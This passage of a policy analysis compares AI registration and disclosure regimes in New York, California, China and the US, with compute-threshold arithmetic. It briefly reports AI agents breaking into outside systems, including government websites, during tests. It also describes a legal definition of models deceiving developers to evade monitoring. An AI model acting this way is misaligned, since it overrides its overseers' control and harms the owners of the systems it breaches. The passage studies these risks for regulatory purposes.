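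| Deadline | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model | Two weeks after the model meets the condition, or it is known that it will | Before public release | On paper, ten working days after launch; in practice, before launch for public chatbots |
| Company | Names, addresses, three contacts | Provider's identity, by implication | Names, address, legal form, contacts | Business licence, legal representative, person responsible for the algorithm |
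| Owners | Yes | No | Optional | Not listed |
| Size or compute | No | Evidence that the model meets the condition | Parameters and compute | Not listed |
| Training data | No | No | Amount and types | Sources; annotation rules for large models |
| Architecture | No | No | General description | Architecture and logic |
| Purpose | No | No | Main and alternative uses | Purpose and functions |
| Risks and tests | No | Optional arguments against classification | Developer's own evaluations; security measures | Self-assessment; for large models, test questions and official testing |
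| Updates | Every two years, or after a material change | None listed | Twice a year | Within ten working days of a change |
| Readers | Public list of filers; contacts withheld | Commission; public list of models | Approved officials; public can check registration | CAC; short public entry |

The deadlines can differ by months for the same model. Suppose a large developer begins a training run in March, partly in New York, and discovers on May 1 that the model will pass the EU's threshold. It uses the model inside the company all summer and releases it worldwide in October. The developer would need a disclosure statement in New York before March, though that statement might not include the model's name. If it planned to offer the model in Europe, it would have to notify the Commission by May 15. The registry that McKernon and colleagues proposed would have no entry until shortly before the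 October release, and Chinese officials would see the model only when the developer applied to offer it in China.

### Safety documents outside the register

Under New York's statute, registration records who the developer is, not what its models can do. The state collects information about capabilities and risks under other sections of the same law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework on its website. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what precautions it then takes, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages risks from internal use. A catastrophic risk is roughly a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to over $1 billion in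 damage, in a single incident.

The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts about the model, such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. It may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it explains, as far as it safely can, what it removed and why.

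Developers send some information to DIGIT in confidence. A large developer sends a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of establishing, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred. Most incidents the law defines involve actual harm, such as a death after developers lose control of a model. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

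Hadfield and colleagues proposed that developers give technical information to the state in confidence, whereas New York has them publish much of it. Publication lets outside researchers compare a company's framework with how its models behave. But a company will probably disclose less in a document that customers, competitors and possible litigants can read than it would to a regulator bound to secrecy. New York's law does not yet require developers to send their frameworks to DIGIT, although the office may consider such a rule.

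California requires developers to publish almost the same documents as New York does, but it has no register. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) notes that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports and use the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California gave oversight to its existing Office of Emergency Services instead of creating a new office, a difference the National Law Review also discusses. A developer that already complies in California will have written most of what New York requires it to publish, so the disclosure statement is one of the few new tasks.

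In return, New York officials get a list of companies that accept that the law applies to them. They can check each company on it for a missing framework or report. Without the list, they would have to work out which developers had passed both the compute and the revenue thresholds. They still have to do this for companies that are not on the list, since a missing name could mean that a developer is exempt or is breaking the law.

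A developer can be fined far more for a missing safety document than for a missing registration. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, which equals nearly three years of the daily fines for not registering. The same maximum applies to materially false statements about catastrophic risk and to a large developer's failure to follow its own framework. On November 17, 2026, the attorney general announced a dedicated unit to enforce the law, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

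The state is also setting up a research centre that will study, among other things, whether AI systems can produce dangerous results, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). Section 1428 does not link the register to such research.

A register that leaves out safety information is less likely to become a licensing scheme, because officials who receive only names, addresses and owners have little reason for concern about a model. DIGIT could change this by adding questions about a model's capabilities to the form.

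## Registering training runs and computing power

Training a large model takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, and during that time there is no product to register. Some proposals would therefore have developers, or the companies that supply their chips, report the computation. Officials would learn of a model while it was still being trained, and they could check the reported amount of computation against a supplier's records.

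China's public-opinion test applies only when a service reaches the public. That timing suits a regulator concerned with what people read, but it comes late for one worried about the theft of an unreleased model or about what a model does during testing. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies disclosed new cases that month of AI agents breaking into outside systems, including government websites, during tests.

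An early draft of a general AI law for China included training compute among the criteria for "critical AI", which would have faced stricter safety and security duties, according to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). China's filing rules contain nothing similar.

### The case for computation

Heim and Koessler compared compute with other ways of identifying models that deserve regulators' attention. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as its training compute rises, a pattern they call a scaling law. Models that predict better tend to have better abilities, some of them dangerous. People also tend to use more capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily, so their failures matter more.

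Several other measures track risk more closely than compute does, but they aren't available before training. A developer can't test a model's abilities or count its users until the model exists. It can estimate the compute in advance because it has to plan and pay for the chips. McKernon and colleagues, who decided against registration during training, give examples of industries where registration does happen this early. In the United States, companies must register a pesticide before they manufacture it, and nuclear facilities go through registration and review from the design phase onwards.

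Outsiders can check compute too. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and can report this without revealing the customer's code or data. Cheating is also harder than with a written description, because a developer that cuts its training compute to stay below a threshold will usually end up with a weaker model. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold mostly spares small companies.

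### How to count it

The rule of thumb given earlier, 6 × parameters × training tokens, comes from counting the arithmetic operations in training. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and only these active parameters count. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and that it had trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

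6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Training DeepSeek-V3 took an estimated 3 × 10^24 floating-point operations, about a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a thirtieth of the American figure of 10^26. That estimate counts only the parameters active for each token. An official who mistakenly counted all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10^25, well above the European threshold, so a registration form has to specify which parameters to count.

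Zhipu AI released a newer model, GLM-5, in February 2026. The company reported 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens, which gives about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. This is twice as much as V3 but still below both thresholds. The estimate leaves out post-training, which turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Including it could matter because GLM-5 is so close to the European threshold.

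A supplier that knows nothing about parameters or tokens can work from the hardware instead:

total FLOP = chips × peak operations per second × seconds × share of peak speed achieved

Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At full speed, about 10,000 of these chips would take a year to reach 10^26 operations. Chips run well below full speed in real training, so a supplier that multiplies the number of chips a customer rents by the rental time gets an upper limit on the operations performed. This limit is enough to rule out most customers. It can't show whether the others trained a large model, because customers use the same chips to train models and to run them for users, and the two may look alike in rental records alone.

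Neither method is exact, and in 2024 there was no standard one. Heim and Koessler thought this mattered little, because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold every year. At that rate, the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds equals about twenty months of growth. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reported that still no known model had passed 10^26.

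### The American reporting rules of 2023 and 2024

The United States came closest to a registry of training runs under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), told the Commerce Department to require reports on models and on computing clusters, which are groups of linked machines that can work on one job. It also told the department to propose reporting by cloud providers. Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the following applied:

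| Subject of the report | Threshold | Who reports |
|---|---|---|
| General model | More than 10^26 operations in training | Developer |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training | Developer |
| Computing cluster | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre, with links of over 100 gigabits per second | Anyone who acquires, develops or possesses it |
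| Foreign customer's training run on an American cloud | More than 10^26 operations on a cluster of that kind | Cloud provider, once Commerce had made a rule |

At full theoretical speed, a cluster that just met the reporting threshold could perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for models, in less than twelve days. At 40 percent of that speed, it would need about a month. Officials who knew where such clusters were would therefore know who could train a reportable model, even if nobody had announced one.

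On January 26, 2024, Commerce began a compulsory survey of companies it believed were developing such models or planning to. In September it proposed a rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), to make the reports regular. Each quarter, a company would email the department's Bureau of Industry and Security about any qualifying training run or cluster it planned for the next six months. A notice due on April 15, for example, would cover plans up to October 15.

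The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions would cover how the company protected the training run from attack, who owned the model's weights, and how it secured them. They would also cover red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. For example, the bureau wanted to know whether tests had shown that a model could copy itself, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, or help people without state backing make biological weapons. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop.

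This was registration in the sense used above, since the bureau could neither delay nor refuse a training run. It was also very narrow. The bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, whereas thousands have filed in China. It expected the work to take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that would be about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time, which is little burden for a company that can afford such a training run.

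The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information on whether American industry can meet the country's defence needs. Much of the rule's justification therefore concerns military suppliers, who might want to build AI into aircraft or signals equipment and would need to know that it was reliable. The bureau also treated dangerous capabilities as a defence matter because adversaries might use them. A registry built to manage public opinion and one built to support defence industries can both collect safety information, but officials may well read it for purposes other than safety.

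Commerce had proposed the separate rule for cloud providers in January 2024. It would have required American providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, providers would also have had to report any transaction with a foreign person that they knew could result in the training of a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid reporting by deliberately not asking. The reports would not have covered American customers training the same model, though those customers would have had to report their own runs.

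President Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, before Commerce had finalized the quarterly reporting requirement. The cloud proposal also rested on an earlier order, from the end of Trump's first term, but in the AGORA database of AI policies, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* is listed as proposed and not enacted. The United States designed a registry of training runs in some detail but never ran one beyond the initial survey, so there is no record of how well companies would have complied.

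### What has replaced them

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, takes a different approach. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order's voluntary scheme, in which developers give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. A classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, which agencies had until August 1 to develop, determines which models are covered.

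Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* notes that the 2023 order required developers to give notice before training and share their test results, but did not encourage them to hand over the models. Of the three levels of visibility, the earlier scheme provided identity and description early, while the new one provides some view of capability much later. A developer can calculate its FLOP total in advance, but it cannot know how a model will do on the benchmark until the model exists, and it may not know the questions even then. The Congressional Research Service also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the criteria are too narrow.

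In September, the White House also reached an agreement with six companies, including OpenAI, Google and the chipmaker Nvidia, on a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. In Congress, Republican senators blocked attempts in September to fast-track two AI safety bills, Lau and colleagues write.

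Only the rules on foreign customers' use of computing power have become stricter. A US export rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a licence for such chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The US government already restricted shipments of these chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around those restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

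Like the 2024 cloud proposal, the rule relies on the fact that somebody has to supply the chips. But it is a licensing rule that depends on where the customer comes from rather than on the size of a training run, and it gives the federal government no record of what American developers are training. State laws partly fill this gap. California, New York and Illinois have enacted oversight of frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York uses the revoked order's figure of 10^26, but only to help decide which companies must register.

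### Six hard cases

A law can base the duty to register on public use of a service, release of a model, training compute, or company spending. No law discussed so far uses spending, but New York's revenue test is similar. A spending test would cover any company that spent more than a set sum on AI development in a year, including start-ups with billions in investment but little revenue, which New York's test leaves out.

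The table applies each trigger to cases that are difficult for at least one of them. A "yes" under spending means only that the company would be on the register, and officials would still have to ask which models it had.

| Case | Public service | Model release | Compute threshold | Company spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model used only inside the company | Arguably no | No | Yes, if the law covers development | Yes |
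| Service sold only to businesses | Uncertain | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Open weights | When someone runs a public service on them | Yes | If the training run was large enough | Original developer only |
| Small model distilled from a large one | Yes, if public | Yes, unless there is a minimum size | Usually no | Only if the developer spends heavily |
| Heavy post-training | Yes, if public | Yes, but perhaps no new filing | Depends on what counts as training | Yes |
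| Training at several sites | Yes, if public | Yes | Yes for the developer; suppliers may miss it | Yes |

Internal use is the best reason to register computing power. A company can use an unreleased model to write its software or carry out research for months, and neither the Chinese test nor the registry that McKernon and colleagues proposed would cover that model. A compute threshold can cover it, but only if the law applies the threshold to development. The 2024 American proposal did this by covering anyone who conducted a large enough training run, whatever they did with the result. A law that covers only models on the market would miss a model used internally, even if it set the same threshold.

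Legislators can also make internal use alone trigger oversight. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US House of Representatives, would have government evaluators test models before a company deploys them internally. The draft would also let a government body limit the inputs to frontier development. Most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

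The registry that McKernon and colleagues proposed leaves much the same doubt as China's rules about whether models sold only to businesses must be registered. It requires registration before the public gets access to a model, either directly or through an API. That would clearly cover a model sold to anyone who opens a business account, but it might not cover one built for three banks, even though that model could have the same abilities. Basing registration on compute or spending avoids this problem because neither depends on who the customers are.

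**Open weights.** When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it. In China, whoever builds a public chatbot on the weights has to file, but posting the weights online is arguably not a service. A release trigger handles this case best, since publication is a clear, dated event. A compute threshold would have missed DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5, whose weights are public. Later modifications are harder to track under any of the four tests. A user who spends a few thousand dollars removing a model's safeguards crosses no threshold for compute or spending, and may never offer the result to anyone else.

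In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model gains many of the large model's abilities but takes far less computing power to train. Suppose a company uses a model with 400 billion parameters to generate 2 trillion tokens of text, then trains a model with 8 billion parameters on them. Training the small model takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) ≈ 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP, about a hundredth of the European threshold.

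The preamble to the EU's AI Act suggests also counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is still about a sixth of the threshold. If the same company made both models, officials would at least know about the large one, but if another company distilled the small model from outputs it had bought, a compute register would contain no trace of the small model. China's test works better here because the provider of a popular chatbot has to file whatever the model's size.

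Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can be worth five to twenty times as much training compute, so a model like DeepSeek-V3 could perform like one trained with 1.6 × 10^25 to 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold. They would still count only the main run, because scaling laws describe that run and because it would be impractical to recount each time another company fine-tunes the model. They also note that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent to the compute, and 14 percent in the largest case they know of, apart from one small robotics model.

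That last reason has weakened since 2024. Developers now put far more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. The EU's preamble would count the compute used for everything that enhances a model before deployment, so GLM-5's total would pass 10^25 if its post-training used about 46 percent as much compute as the main run.

A release trigger can also miss post-training gains that nobody has tested for. The 20 percent margin that McKernon and colleagues suggest for new filings applies to test results as well as compute, so a version with 14 percent more compute and much better hacking skills would need a new filing only if somebody had run a test that showed the improvement.

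Training across several sites mainly complicates reporting by compute suppliers. It doesn't affect a registration duty triggered by public service or release, and developers can easily add up their own compute. Under the 2023 order, a cluster had to be reported only if its machines were in a single data centre, and a foreign customer's training run only if it took place on such a cluster. A company that split its work between two data centres could fall outside both duties. The 2024 proposal dropped the single-site condition for clusters but raised the required link speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, so sites with slower connections between them could still fall outside the cluster reporting duty.

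Training runs are even harder to detect when developers split them between suppliers. If a developer runs half of a 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP job with each of two cloud providers, each provider sees only 6 × 10^25 FLOP and may have no reason to suspect a larger run. A single authority would need both providers' records to calculate the total, and it would have trouble getting them if one provider were abroad.

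A threshold based on spending avoids this problem because the same company pays wherever the chips are, but the law would have to define which spending counts. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. A law that counted only final runs would need a very low threshold to cover such a company, while one that counted all research would also cover companies that spend large sums on AI without training frontier models.

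### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler would use a compute threshold to select models for a closer look, not to measure how dangerous they are. They think evaluations and risk assessments should then determine which safety measures the developer has to take. They would let some precautions apply automatically, provided officials could lift any that proved unnecessary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly calls compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", further removed from harm than a model's capabilities are, but values it because it is relatively easy to measure.

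The researcher Sara Hooker questioned in 2024 whether compute tracks risk well and argued that compute thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for and how existing laws use them. But they accept that as training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same ability, so models below a fixed threshold become increasingly capable. "Effective compute", which adjusts for such improvements, would track ability better, but it is much harder to measure.

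This would be a reason to lower thresholds over time, but cheaper computing is a reason to raise them, because it lets smaller companies reach any fixed threshold. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that in October 2026 the investor David Sacks objected to a draft federal bill, which he said Anthropic had written, because it treated models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. He said it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On the figures above, the bill would not yet cover GLM-5's main training run, so a company can still do a great deal below the threshold. But his prediction is plausible given how fast training compute has grown.

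How serious a problem a low threshold is depends on what companies above it have to do. Registering takes a harmless developer a few days, whereas applying for a licence may take months. The objection to a low threshold is therefore much stronger for the MONITOR Act, one of the bills Hashim and colleagues describe, which would require approval before the release of an advanced model.

The filter argument is less convincing for models below the threshold. Officials can examine a harmless model above it and release that model from further duties, but they never examine a dangerous model that the threshold missed. Lowering the threshold for all models would help only a little, since the distilled model in the example above would fall below even a tenth of the European threshold if officials counted only its own training. The 2023 order instead set a threshold for biological data a thousand times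 lower than the general one, and McKernon and colleagues would do the same for other dangerous fields.

Heim and Koessler suggest adding the number of users as a criterion, to include models that are widely used even if they were trained with modest computing power. China's 2026 rules on AI companions already use such a criterion. A registry with both criteria would cover large unreleased models as well as small popular ones. It would still miss a small model that a few people used for cyberattacks, unless the developer had trained it on enough specialised data to pass a lower threshold.

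## What a self-described filing tells a regulator

The social network Weibo ranks the topics its users are discussing in a "hot search" list. In the public part of its filing, the company explained the ranking with a formula, which Sheehan and Du used in 2022 to show how little the registry's public entries reveal:

score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

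Weibo's formula for its list of popular topics may be accurate, but someone who knew nothing about Weibo could have guessed that the list depends on how often people search for, discuss and share each topic. The formula does not show how Weibo measures each of these, over what period, or how it sets the coefficient.

The ranking depends on those details. Suppose one topic scores 80 for searches and 10 each for discussion and dissemination, while another scores 30 on all three. If the coefficient is 1 for the first topic and 1.2 for the second, the second leads by 108 to 100. If the second topic's coefficient is 1.1, it scores 99 and the first topic leads. An official who had only the formula could not predict which topic would lead, or tell whether Weibo had favoured one of them.

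### What only officials can read

Sheehan and Du found in the registry's user manual that companies must also give officials the names and sources of their training datasets, whether open-source or self-built. Companies must declare whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information, and they upload their security self-assessment as a PDF. The manual mentions further pages on strategy and on preventing risks but does not show them.

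Sheehan and Du found no sign that registration gave the government direct access to companies' algorithms or the underlying code, although some observers had believed it did. Officials received a company's account of its algorithm, and the registry gave them no way to check that account against the algorithm itself. If a company listed a self-built dataset, for example, officials learned the dataset's name but could not examine its contents.

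In 2022 it was also unclear how thorough the self-assessments were. Pi and colleagues have since compared the CAC's templates for them. All seven cover risk mitigation and users' rights, and each adds topics that suit the type of algorithm:

| Template | Additional topics |
|---|---|
| Personalized recommendation; information retrieval; ranking | Governance of content; diversity of content |
| Content filtering | Governance of content |
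| Scheduling | Evaluation of decisions; model security |
| Generative AI for other businesses | Model security; data security |
| Generative AI for end users | Governance of content; model security; data security |

These templates make it harder for companies to avoid the subject. A food delivery company has to explain how it evaluates its dispatch algorithm's decisions, and cannot fill the report with assurances about offensive content. But a company can still answer vaguely or falsely. Pi and colleagues worked from public documents, so they could not observe how officials check the answers or whether those officials have the staff to do it.

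Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which employees of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, resorted to metaphors and simplified language to communicate with CAC officials. This is weak evidence that the officials lacked technical expertise, because it is a single second-hand account from 2022 or earlier and engineers in every industry simplify things for outsiders. Still, an official who understands only the metaphor cannot judge whether a filing's technical description is right. The CAC has presumably learned a good deal since then from testing hundreds of chatbots, though perhaps mainly about the text they produce.

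### When a self-report informs

A company's description of its own system is good evidence if it is specific enough to be wrong, if someone outside the company can check it, and if the company would be worse off making a false statement than a true one. These conditions depend on each other. Almost any ranking of popular topics would fit Weibo's formula, so nobody could prove it false, and even a very large fine for false statements would not make it more informative.

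A company that cared only about money would compare two costs. The expected cost of lying is p × F, where p is the chance that the authorities find out and F is the penalty. Telling the truth costs T, perhaps through lawsuits, lost trade secrets or a delayed launch. The company has a reason to lie, or to leave the field blank, whenever

p × F < T.

Suppose the fine for lying is $1 million, New York's maximum for a first violation, and a company that lies has a one in ten chance of being fined. Lying then costs $100,000 on average, which is very little for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

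The incentive to hide training data can be much stronger. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). A developer that feared a similar claim would save money by concealing its sources even if the authorities were certain to find out and fine it $1 million. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to disclose information about their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that developers may rationally ignore such laws if an honest answer would expose them to more serious liability under copyright or privacy law.

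Companies have other reasons to be truthful, including their reputation and the risk that an employee will report them. But California's legislature weakened some of these incentives while considering SB 53. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and exempted false statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption is fair to developers, because an honest estimate of catastrophic risk may turn out to be wrong, but it also makes false statements about that risk, the most important ones, the hardest to punish.

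### The 2024 registry proposal, field by field

McKernon and colleagues proposed collecting much more technical information than New York does. The fields in their plan meet the three conditions to very different degrees:

| Field | How specific is it? | Who could check it? | What might the truth cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company and owner | Exact, though ownership is optional | Anyone with access to company records | Usually little |
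| Parameters | Within 10 percent | Anyone, if the weights are public; otherwise mainly the developer | A trade secret |
| Training compute | Within 10 percent | The chip supplier, roughly | A trade secret; further legal duties |
| Data sources | Not required at first | Hardly anyone without access to the data | Copyright and privacy claims |
| Security | A description, unless the government sets a scale | Inspectors or auditors | Pressure to spend more; help to attackers if it leaks |
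| Evaluation results | Depends on the detail given | Anyone able to repeat the tests | Closer scrutiny; perhaps a delayed release |

The company's identity is the most reliable entry in the filing, but it tells a regulator the least about the model. Evaluation results are the most informative, but they are difficult to check, and disclosing poor ones could harm the company.

Officials could check some of the numbers against each other. At least for a model that uses all its parameters, they could estimate training compute from the parameter and token counts with a rule of thumb. If every figure were wrong by the full margin that McKernon and colleagues allow, 5 percent for tokens and 10 percent for parameters and compute, the reported compute could be as low as 78 percent of the estimate (0.9 / (1.1 × 1.05)) or as high as 129 percent (1.1 / (0.9 × 0.95)).

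In the earlier example, the calculated training compute for the model with 400 billion parameters was 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If its developer reported 9 × 10^24, just below the EU's threshold, the reported total would be only 25 percent of the calculated one. Post-training could explain a total well above the expected range, but one so far below it has no obvious honest explanation, so an official who did the arithmetic would have reason to question the filing. The check fails if the developer understates all the numbers consistently, and officials would then need the chip supplier's records.

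Regulators cannot check written descriptions this way. McKernon and colleagues expected particular trouble with descriptions of architecture, which regulators would struggle to verify and developers would therefore have a reason to keep vague. Descriptions of security have the same problem, because almost any laboratory could truthfully write that it encrypts its weights and restricts access to them. McKernon and colleagues therefore want governments to adopt a common scale, such as the security levels for model weights developed by the research organisation RAND. An inspector could then check whether a developer met the level it claimed. They acknowledge that the agency would need its own security experts or outside auditors.

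For evaluations, one proposal is to ask companies, where possible, for the result on each test question as well as the overall score. Officials with access to the model could then repeat a sample of the questions. They could not check a general assurance that the model poses no serious biological risk in this way. But a company that tests thoroughly would have more bad results to report than one that barely tests. A regulator that counted every bad result against the company would discourage the tests it most needs.

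### How complete Western disclosures are

Wan and colleagues scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclosed about their main models, using 100 indicators. The average score in 2025 was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. The companies were especially secretive about training data and training compute, which are central to most proposals for a registry. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

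The average was 58 in 2024, but Stanford HAI notes that the 2025 edition used new criteria, which may explain part of the fall. The index measures whether a company disclosed information, not whether the information was true. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. If that is right, voluntary disclosure is unlikely to improve much without a legal duty.

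Companies disclosed more about evaluations, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, even though such overlap can raise a model's score. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found similar gaps in system cards, the reports companies publish about their models. The cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about their methods.

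These scores mostly reflect voluntary disclosures by companies, whereas SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law's approach as letting companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify their claims.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reported that five large developers had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But it said the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions. The lack of thresholds matters here because a framework without numbers is difficult to violate. The institute campaigns for stronger AI safety measures, and its seven reviewers graded strictly, giving the highest mark, a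 C+, to Anthropic.

SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traces 710 commitments through 12 framework revisions by seven developers to determine whether someone who read only the company's explanation would learn of each material change.

Eight of the revisions came with an explanation. Those eight contained 392 material changes, and the explanations did not properly identify 252 of them (64 percent). Under a more lenient standard, which requires mentioning only the type of commitment and not the direction or substance of the change, the explanations left out 118 (30 percent). xAI explained none of its four revisions.

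Companies were also more likely to leave unflattering changes out of their explanations. Across all 12 revisions, three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. When companies explained a revision, they did not identify 70 percent of these changes, compared with 52 percent of changes that strengthened a commitment. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one threshold as research "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The new version referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement described the company's capability levels as "sharpened".

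SB 53 does not seem to have improved matters so far. On the strict reading, the share was 60 percent in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67 percent in the five after, but eight revisions are too few to show an effect in either direction. Language models did much of the coding, and nobody but Zhu checked it independently. The models disagreed mainly about whether an explanation had identified a change fully or only partly, so the 30 percent figure is probably the safer one.

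Zhu would require developers to list every material change and its direction. A registry could also help by keeping a dated copy of each version, so that the regulator could check a developer's list of changes. Readers cannot check the list in Anthropic's separate compliance framework, for example, because it covers four versions and Anthropic has withdrawn the first three.

Confidential filings are harder to assess. SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of the risks from models used inside the company but, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), it does not specify what developers should disclose about these deployments. The paper suggests more precise questions, such as how long models generally work without human direction (seconds, minutes, hours or days) and what proportion of changes to the training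 process a human expert reviews. An auditor could compare the answers to both with the company's records, whereas a request to summarize the risks invites the kind of answer that Weibo gave.

### What even a vague filing achieves

Defenders of registration can argue that even a vague filing is worth having, partly because it establishes who is responsible for an algorithm. A Chinese company must prove that it employs the person it names as responsible, so it cannot easily claim after a failure that nobody was in charge, even if the filing's technical description is useless.

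A filing also commits the company to an account that others can use against it later. Charnock and colleagues point out that disclosures in general leave a record that can be compared with the company's future claims and behaviour. For example, OpenAI's safety framework calls for special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. In a February 2026 dispute reported by Fortune (2026), a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without those safeguards and had therefore violated SB 53. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

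The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI only because OpenAI had published a commitment, but the commitment's ambiguity also gave OpenAI its defence. This weakens this part of the case for vague filings, because a company risks little by signing a statement that almost any conduct would satisfy. Liability for false statements is useful mainly for specific fields, such as compute, and for commitments that include numbers.

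Incomplete filings can also show officials what to ask next. In 2022 two British police forces registered a tool for predicting domestic abuse, detailing its data sources and listing 46 risk factors. According to Pi and colleagues, the forces promised in the entry to add an impact assessment before using the tool, but by 2025 nobody had added one or updated the entry. The news that the forces had put the tool on hold came from other sources. Still, anyone who read the outdated entry could see that the assessment was missing and ask why.

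Registry entries can be informative together even when each one is poor. Pi and colleagues used the thin public records of China's registry to trace the growth of generative AI and the concentration of repeat filings among a few large companies. Officials can do the same with the fuller files to understand the industry, but aggregate patterns are less useful for frontier models, where the concern may be a single model from one of a handful of developers.

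Sheehan and Du call a basic record that officials can build on "scaffolding". They compare the registry with China's early attempts to control the internet and social media. Many people thought those attempts were clumsy and futile, but officials gradually learned how the industry worked and tightened the rules until they had the control they wanted.

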